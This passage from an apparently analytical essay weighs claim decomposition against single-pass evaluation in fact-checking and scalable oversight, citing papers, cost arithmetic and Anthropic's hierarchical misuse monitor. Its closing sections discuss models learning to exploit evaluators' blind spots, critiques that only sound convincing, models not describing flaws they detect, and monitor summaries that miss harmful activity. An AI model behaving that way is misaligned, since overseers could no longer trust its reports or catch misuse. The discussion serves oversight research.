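Fact-checkers can split even a single criterion. Suppose a sentence in the regulator's summary states that accidents rose to 40 and that most involved vehicles. A checker can judge the sentence as a whole or judge its two claims separately. Studies differ on whether splitting helps.

*MiniCheck* (2024) tested claims against documents the checker already had. Splitting each claim into its two to four component facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialised checkers. It also multiplied time and cost by two to four, so the paper recommends against splitting until there is a clear benefit.

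*QuanTemp* (2024) found that splitting numerical claims into parts helped when the checker had to find evidence. The improvement was largest for partly true claims, and the paper attributes it to better searches. A question about one part of a claim can retrieve a document that a search for the whole claim would miss.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tests this more directly. On one set of claims, splitting raised F1 by about 6 points when each smaller claim came with its own evidence, but the gain disappeared when they all came with the same evidence as the original claim. On another set, adding smaller claims with no evidence of their own lowered the score by almost 7 points. Splitting therefore seems to help when it brings in better evidence, and a checker that already has the right document gains little from it.

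The rule for combining the answers can also lower accuracy. *DecMetrics* (2025) reports slightly lower accuracy after splitting and attributes the drop to its requirement that every part of a claim have support. Under that rule, a claim that is true in every important respect can fail because one trivial detail is hard to verify. A weighted average would avoid this, but it could also pass a claim with one serious error.

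Splitting a text into claims can introduce errors. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) examined FActScore, which rates a text by the share of its component facts that a source supports. The score for the same text changed with the splitting method. With one method, the original claim supported only 86% of the smaller claims, so a text could lose marks for things it never stated. The paper recommends removing such claims before checking the rest.

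No single way of splitting claims works best for every checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that the effect of splitting varies with input length and the strength of the checking model. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites systems that became more accurate by splitting claims, but also evidence that splitting too finely can do harm.

### Training one call to replace many

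*VeriFastScore* (2025) replaces a split pipeline with a single call. The older system, VeriScore, goes through a response sentence by sentence, extracts verifiable claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and checks them one at a time. VeriFastScore gathers evidence for larger pieces of the response, then uses one trained model to extract and check all the claims in a single pass.

| Average time per response | VeriScore | VeriFastScore |
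|---|---|---|
| Finding evidence | 21.4 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Extracting and checking claims | 83.0 seconds | 9.5 seconds |

The paper reports that the new system is 6.6 times faster overall and 9.9 times faster without the search. Dividing the average times gives smaller factors of 4.5 and 8.7, perhaps because the paper averaged the speedups of individual responses. API costs fell by 39%, proportionally much less than time did.

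The two systems' scores correlated at 0.80 on individual responses and 0.94 on model averages. VeriFastScore is therefore a good substitute for VeriScore when ranking models, but a less reliable one when judging whether a particular response is accurate. Both correlations measure agreement with VeriScore, not with human judgments. VeriFastScore was trained on labels produced by VeriScore, so it may have learned VeriScore's mistakes too.

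*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a similar idea to rubrics. The researchers first compared a model's verdicts when it graded all criteria together with its verdicts when it graded each one separately. On medical conversations, Qwen3-32B's two sets of verdicts agreed on 88.7% of criteria but matched completely for only 36% of conversations. A single disagreement rules out a complete match, so with ten independent criteria, 88.7% agreement on each would produce one only 30% of the time. Random variation explains little of the disagreement, since repeated runs of the same design agreed at least 98% of the time.

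They then trained each model to make its joint verdicts more like its separate ones. During training, the model grades all the criteria in one call. A slowly updated copy of the model processes the reasoning about each criterion with the other criteria removed, and the training moves the model's predictions towards the copy's. On questions about research, training raised the agreement between Qwen3-8B's joint and separate verdicts from 77.4% to 91.4%. For Qwen3-32B on the medical conversations, agreement fell slightly, to 88.1%.

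The method is cheap because it needs no human labels, but it treats the separate verdicts as correct. If a model misjudges a criterion when grading it alone, training will teach it to make the same mistake in a joint call. Evaluators using either system still need some separate checks, first to produce the training data and later to test whether the single call still matches them on new kinds of material.

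## Did decomposition lose on cost or on quality?

Only weak evidence suggests that evaluation moved towards single passes because recursive trees gave good judgments but used too much computation. Developers still use trees for some work, the 2021 book tree produced poor summaries, and the researchers who built it expected a single call to save little computation. Difficulty training the tree and, later, larger context windows explain the change at least as well.

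### Competitiveness and the alignment tax

The explanation is about competitiveness, which is whether a safer method uses few enough resources and performs well enough for developers to choose it over the alternative. A related term, the alignment tax, refers to what developers give up to make an AI system do what people intend. Markovial's *Alignment Tax* notes that this can be working time, computation or performance. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the iterated amplification proposal and credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano suggests either making developers willing to accept the tax or reducing it until they would accept it anyway.

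*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. A training procedure is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the AI it produces can do the jobs people want AI for. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020), published two months earlier, had already distinguished between competitiveness on performance, cost and date.

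An evaluation tree that supplies a training signal makes training less competitive if it is slow or expensive, and if it is inaccurate, the model learns the wrong things and performs worse. The claim that trees lost on cost alone means that they failed on training competitiveness but were good enough on performance. Hubinger treated whether amplification performs well enough as an open question. A tree can do whatever a task requires if people can always break hard tasks into easier ones, but it would fall short if the task needs flashes of insight that a tree of people cannot reproduce.

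Worse performance can sometimes be expressed as extra computation. Jan Leike, who managed the 2021 book project with Christiano, suggests a way to do this in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. If an aligned model needs T% more computation to match an unaligned one, its performance tax is T%. A model that always has to write two answers and keep the better one has a performance tax of 100%.

This works only if more computation can restore the quality. Extra calls would probably not have fixed the 2021 model's *Pride and Prejudice* mistake, for example, because the passage lacked the necessary context. In such a case, a larger budget solves the cost problem but not the quality problem.

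### The argument that cost decided it

The argument has four premises:

1. Developers stopped using recursive trees for evaluation.
2. The trees judged about as well as the alternative.
3. The trees cost more.
4. Given two equally good methods, developers choose the cheaper one.

If all four are true, cost would have been enough to cause the change. But developers could instead have chosen a single call because it is simpler to build.

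Price changes could help to separate cost from quality. In September 2026, OpenAI's surcharge on long inputs made splitting a very large codebase cheaper than a single pass. By November, with a newer model and no surcharge, splitting cost more. If developers choose by price, they should have split more often in September than in November. Usage figures for those months would show whether they did.

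### Trees that changed form

Three members of the OpenAI team behind the book experiment, including Leike and Jeff Wu, did turn to something else. Nine months later, they and four colleagues published *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), for which they trained models to write critiques, short comments that point out a flaw in an answer. The main task was finding flaws in a summary of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Labelers found about 50% more flaws with the model's critiques than without them. When a person had written the summary to be misleading, labelers with critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often.

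Critiques keep part of the older idea, since a critique is a decomposition with a single subtask. In the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike describes a critique model as the simplest assistant in recursive reward modelling. A person who has trouble finding a bug in code can more easily confirm one that a critique points out.

The team did not replace the book tree with a single pass over a book. Most of the texts in the critique experiment had fewer than 2,048 tokens, so a labeler could read one in minutes. The purpose had also changed, from saving people's time to helping them find flaws they miss even when they have time to read everything. The relative cost of a tree and a single pass therefore has little bearing on the choice to use critiques.

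Anthropic later used a summary tree to detect misuse that no single interaction would reveal. In October 2024 it had launched a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, and a request to click a button could be part of a software test or of a click farm that defrauds advertisers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. One call summarises each interaction, reducing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. Another call summarises those summaries, usually for one user at a time, and rates the potential harm. Staff then review the most worrying cases.

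They say they split the work because the context window let a model review only one interaction at a time. Even a million-token window would often be too small. If a user has 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each, a single pass would have to read 30 million tokens. If each interaction is first summarized in 300 tokens, the call that reads the summaries needs only 90,000.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the interaction summaries with the originals. They judged 96% accurate enough for deciding whether the use was harmful, and 98% complete enough. At those rates, about 12 of the 300 summaries would be too inaccurate and about six too incomplete. That may be acceptable for finding a pattern across many interactions, but it is riskier when a single interaction contains the only evidence of harm. Anthropic therefore used the tree alongside ordinary classifiers, which check interactions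 one by one.

The table compares these systems with PaperBench, which splits the grading of each attempt to replicate a paper into hundreds of requirements.

| System | What each call works on | What people check |
|---|---|---|
| Book tree, 2021 | A passage, or a group of summaries | Summaries at every level during training, and final summaries against the book |
| Critique model, 2022 | A short text and an answer about it | The answer, with the critique's help |
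| Anthropic's monitor, 2025 | One interaction, or one user's summaries | Reports that suggest harm, and some of the interactions behind them |
| PaperBench, 2025 | One requirement, with the relevant code | The rubric, and a sample of the grades |

The claim that developers stopped using trees is therefore too strong. It also overstates how far trees had been adopted. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Anthropic's monitor is not a counterexample, because it looks for misuse by customers and does not grade the work of a more capable model. If trees for grading such work never got beyond research, single passes did not displace them.

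### Whether the trees judged as well

The 2021 experiment cannot show that trees were as good as single passes, because Wu and colleagues did not train a model on whole books for comparison. It also tested how well a tree could write summaries, which is a different skill from judging them. On average, the summaries were much worse than those written by people, so there is no reason to assume from this experiment that a tree's verdicts would have been good.

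The available comparisons with other methods gave mixed results. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, a model answering from the tree's summaries had a best score of 21.6 on ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording with the reference answers. An earlier system that searched the text for relevant passages scored 32.0 with far fewer parameters. OpenAI amended its original claim about this test after learning of earlier work with better results. The comparison put the tree method at a disadvantage, though, because its summariser had no training for question answering, and the researchers thought the model answering the questions was a primary bottleneck.

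On BookSum, the tree with a 175-billion-parameter model beat earlier systems that had no access to the reference summaries. Its advantage was less clear when the models were closer in size. The 6-billion-parameter tree scored 36.8 for shared words, below the 39.5 of an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on BookSum, but it scored much higher on a measure of similarity in meaning, at 0.125 against 0.060.

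The researchers also found that moving the points where the program cut each book into passages changed the tree's summaries significantly, even at a setting that removes the usual randomness from the model's writing. If a tree were used to judge a regulator's report, its verdict might similarly depend on where the report was cut.

Stronger evidence for decomposition came from Ought, which developed the research assistant Elicit. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues had developers start with a simple sequence of model calls, find the step that failed, and split or improve it. They repeated this on three tasks and measured accuracy on held-out papers.

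| Task | Simpler method | After repeated improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the placebo in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Assessing whether participants followed the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answering questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

Part of these large gains came from the developers' work on prompts and other details rather than from splitting. Reppert and colleagues also attribute most of the benefit to better use of long context. If they are right, the advantage should shrink as models get better at using long inputs directly.

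The RLM experiments do not show equal quality either. GPT-5 counted over a long list more accurately as an RLM than in a single call, while a small RLM did worse than direct reading on much shorter documents. The cost argument applies only when the two methods are about equal in quality. If decomposition is worse, a developer can reject it without looking at the price, and if it is better, the developer has to decide how much the extra accuracy is worth.

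### The researchers expected little saving

The 2021 tree saved human time, but it takes more model calls than a single pass. Whether trees cost more therefore depends on whether the developer is paying for human time or model calls.

Wu and colleagues briefly considered distilling the tree into a single model that would summarize a whole book directly, as Christiano and colleagues had suggested in 2018. They noted that this would require a very large context window, which would add complexity. They also expected it to save little computation in use, because most of the computation was at the leaves.

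A rough calculation supports that expectation. If each summary is a fraction c as long as its input, a tree reads about N/(1 − c) tokens for a book of N tokens. A single model still has to read the book, so it avoids only the reading above the leaves:

share of reading saved = 1 − N ÷ [N/(1 − c)] = c

The researchers generally aimed for summaries 10% to 20% as long as their input, so the saving would also be 10% to 20%.

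The saving would have been larger with carried-over context included. But the researchers believed at the time that it would be small, so it is hard to argue that they stopped using the tree to save computation.

The remark is only about the computation needed to run a finished summariser, not to train one. It also doesn't cover later developers, who pay by the token and could reasonably reject the 224-call tree on price.

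### When a higher price matters

Developers plausibly choose the cheaper of two equally good methods. In PaperBench, for example, the o3-mini judge was almost as accurate as o1 at about a twelfth of the cost, so there was little reason to pay for o1. Few pairs of methods are so easy to compare, and how much a price difference matters depends on what the developer is buying.

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* makes this point about alignment work in general. In a competitive market for language models, even a 10% performance tax might be too much, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper rival. AI systems that do alignment research don't compete for customers, so a tax of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable. If such research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget without the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise the cost to only 11% of that budget.

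Evaluation during development is more like the second case, since customers do not pay for each verdict. If single-pass evaluation used 1% of a development budget, at 2026 prices a tree of 13 large calls would use about 1.3% and the 2021 tree about 4.8%. A developer could easily accept the increase to 1.3% for a small gain in accuracy, or for notes that make errors easier to find. Price matters more when a judge scores millions of outputs during reinforcement learning, where evaluation can be a large part of the bill. The cost argument is therefore strongest for training signals and weakest for occasional audits.

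### Other explanations, and when they could apply

The difficulty of training the tree fits the timing of OpenAI's move to critiques better than any other explanation. Labels from the full tree had not improved the final summaries, and the last large model was worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues suspected several causes. Each round of training changed the model's summaries, so the higher levels kept receiving inputs unlike those the model had trained on. The mix of tasks may also have been wrong, since leaves make up almost nine-tenths of the calls in a typical tree but were only about a third of the tasks in reinforcement learning.

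The best full-tree model did better on the higher-level tasks and worse on the lower-level ones than the model trained on first subtrees. The last full-tree model was worse at every level, so that trade-off doesn't explain the disappointing results. The researchers had no good explanation and left the question to future work. Results like these gave them a reason to try another method, regardless of what model calls cost.

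Larger context windows cannot explain the move in 2022, because the critique experiment used short texts, but they probably matter more for what happened afterwards. In 2021, OpenAI listed three advantages of decomposition: people could evaluate summaries faster, they could trace how the model wrote them, and the method worked on books of any length. Once a model could read a whole book in one call, the third advantage disappeared for most books.

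Developers who welcomed the larger windows mostly describe better results and simpler software. In customer comments that Anthropic published in March 2026, the makers of a code-review agent credited the million-token window with better reviews, a simpler system and lower token use. Another customer used to have to compress the context as soon as users loaded large files, and lost detail on the work that mattered most. A third said details vanished in the middle of debugging. These comments are promotional and not a fair sample, but lost information is a more prominent complaint in them than price.

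Model judges removed a different advantage of decomposition. In 2021, splitting the task saved hours of human reading. By 2023, GPT-4 could do some of the judging, and a model can read a whole book in seconds. This explanation is still based on cost, but it differs from the original claim because decomposition stopped saving human time, the most expensive resource, rather than becoming too expensive itself.

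The last two explanations lead to different predictions. If the context window was the reason for splitting, decomposition should still be used where the material is too long for one call, whereas if human labour was the reason, it should still be used where people do the checking. Anthropic's monitor meets both conditions, so we can't tell from it which reason mattered more. A better test would use material that fits in one window but still needs human review, such as a long contract.

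Simpler engineering may have favored the single pass throughout. A single call doesn't require choosing where to cut the text, coordinating levels or carrying over earlier summaries. The book project's researchers listed one such complication among their mistakes. They had labelers work through the first leaves of a book in one sitting, which saved time but gave the labelers more context than the model had, and handling this mismatch complicated the infrastructure.

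*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* counts researchers' time and infrastructure as part of an alignment tax. If "cost" includes engineering time, the cost explanation becomes much more plausible, but it is no longer about the price of extra calls. If cost also includes lost performance, as the alignment tax does, the explanation cannot be wrong, because any reason for leaving a method counts as a cost. The explanation can be tested only if cost means something narrower, such as money spent on model calls.

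### Reasons the researchers have given

In the statements below, none of the main participants gives the price of model calls as the reason for moving away from decomposition trees.

- **Wu and colleagues.** The limitations that they discuss are incoherent summaries, difficulty training the higher levels, and tasks that may not split into independent parts. In a mystery novel, for example, a detail may turn out to be important only much later. They do call one approach prohibitively expensive, but that was having people write all the lower summaries.
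- **Saunders and colleagues.** The introduction to their paper presents critiques as a natural way to expose misleading answers. It cites amplification and recursive reward modelling as sources of the idea and does not describe them as too expensive.
- **Leike.** In the part of the AXRP interview about scalable oversight, Leike explains why critiques help but gives no reason for moving away from trees. The post on alignment taxes argues that costs discourage adoption in general, without discussing trees.
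- **Christiano.** The 2018 amplification paper conceded that solving pieces independently can be much less efficient than treating a problem as a whole. This comes closest to the cost explanation, but it was a warning about a proposal, three years before the book experiment.
- **Ought.** Reppert and colleagues predicted that training on final results would eventually far outperform methods built from visible steps, unless those methods got better infrastructure. The defeat they expected was on performance.

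This is weak evidence against the cost explanation, because researchers seldom publish their reasons for dropping a line of work and could have discussed price privately. But anyone who claims that cost was the deciding reason needs positive evidence, and these statements do not provide it.

### Whether anyone checks the tree

A supporter of decomposition could object that its main benefit is letting people check the work, which accuracy and cost don't measure. Reppert and colleagues argue that for some tasks the process matters as much as the result. The quality of a long-range forecast, for instance, depends on its assumptions, evidence and reasoning, and nobody can wait decades to score it. If people reward only the final answer, a model may learn to produce work that looks sound, or even systematic, but is worse in ways that are hard to measure. It may also learn to exploit gaps in the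 evaluators' judgement.

On this view, a tree is better than a single pass with the same agreement score, because it also provides intermediate notes that a person can inspect. The cost argument would then fail at its second premise, because the comparison showing the methods to be equal would have left out the value of those notes.

But notes help only if someone reads them. People who supplied the labels in 2021 had to look at individual summaries, but when models make all 224 calls, a person may read only the verdict at the root, as with a single pass. Checking every call by hand would use up the time that splitting was meant to save.

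The checking in Ought's case studies was more limited. Developers who already had the correct answers inspected individual steps to find out why an answer was wrong. This is a good way to improve a system before using it, but it does not mean that anyone will check the steps when the system judges new work with no known answer.

Anthropic's monitor is closer to what supporters of trees have in mind. A reviewer first reads the summary of a user's activity. If it indicates a possible violation, the reviewer opens the interactions it cites and a random sample of others. The tree directs a small amount of human attention to where it is most likely to matter, and Sumers and colleagues found its upper summaries highly reliable in practice.

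Because the model selects most of what the reviewer sees, the reviewer has no reason to look further if a summary omits the harmful activity. Even when something else prompts a review, random sampling is a limited safeguard. If one of a user's 300 interactions is harmful and the summary does not cite it, a random sample of ten would include it only about 3% of the time.

Notes can also look more informative than they are. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, suggested that training might produce critiques that merely sound good to people. Leike agreed that this was an important concern and wanted to measure how often it happens. In earlier related work, Saunders and colleagues measured the gap between how well a model could distinguish flawed answers from sound ones and how well it could describe the flaws. Larger models showed no clear trend towards closing that gap, so the notes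 in a tree might leave out problems that the model can detect.

Leike describes a test that could settle part of this dispute. Researchers take a good piece of work, add a subtle flaw to one copy, and give reviewers one of the two versions at random. They then measure how often reviewers find the flaw with different kinds of assistance. The researchers need to know only that the altered copy is worse, not what a perfect answer would be. For the regulator's summary, one group of reviewers could receive the tree's notes and another the single call's reasons and citations, with the same time to find a planted error. If the group with the tree's notes found the error more often, the difference would give a measure of the notes' value to compare with the extra cost of producing them.
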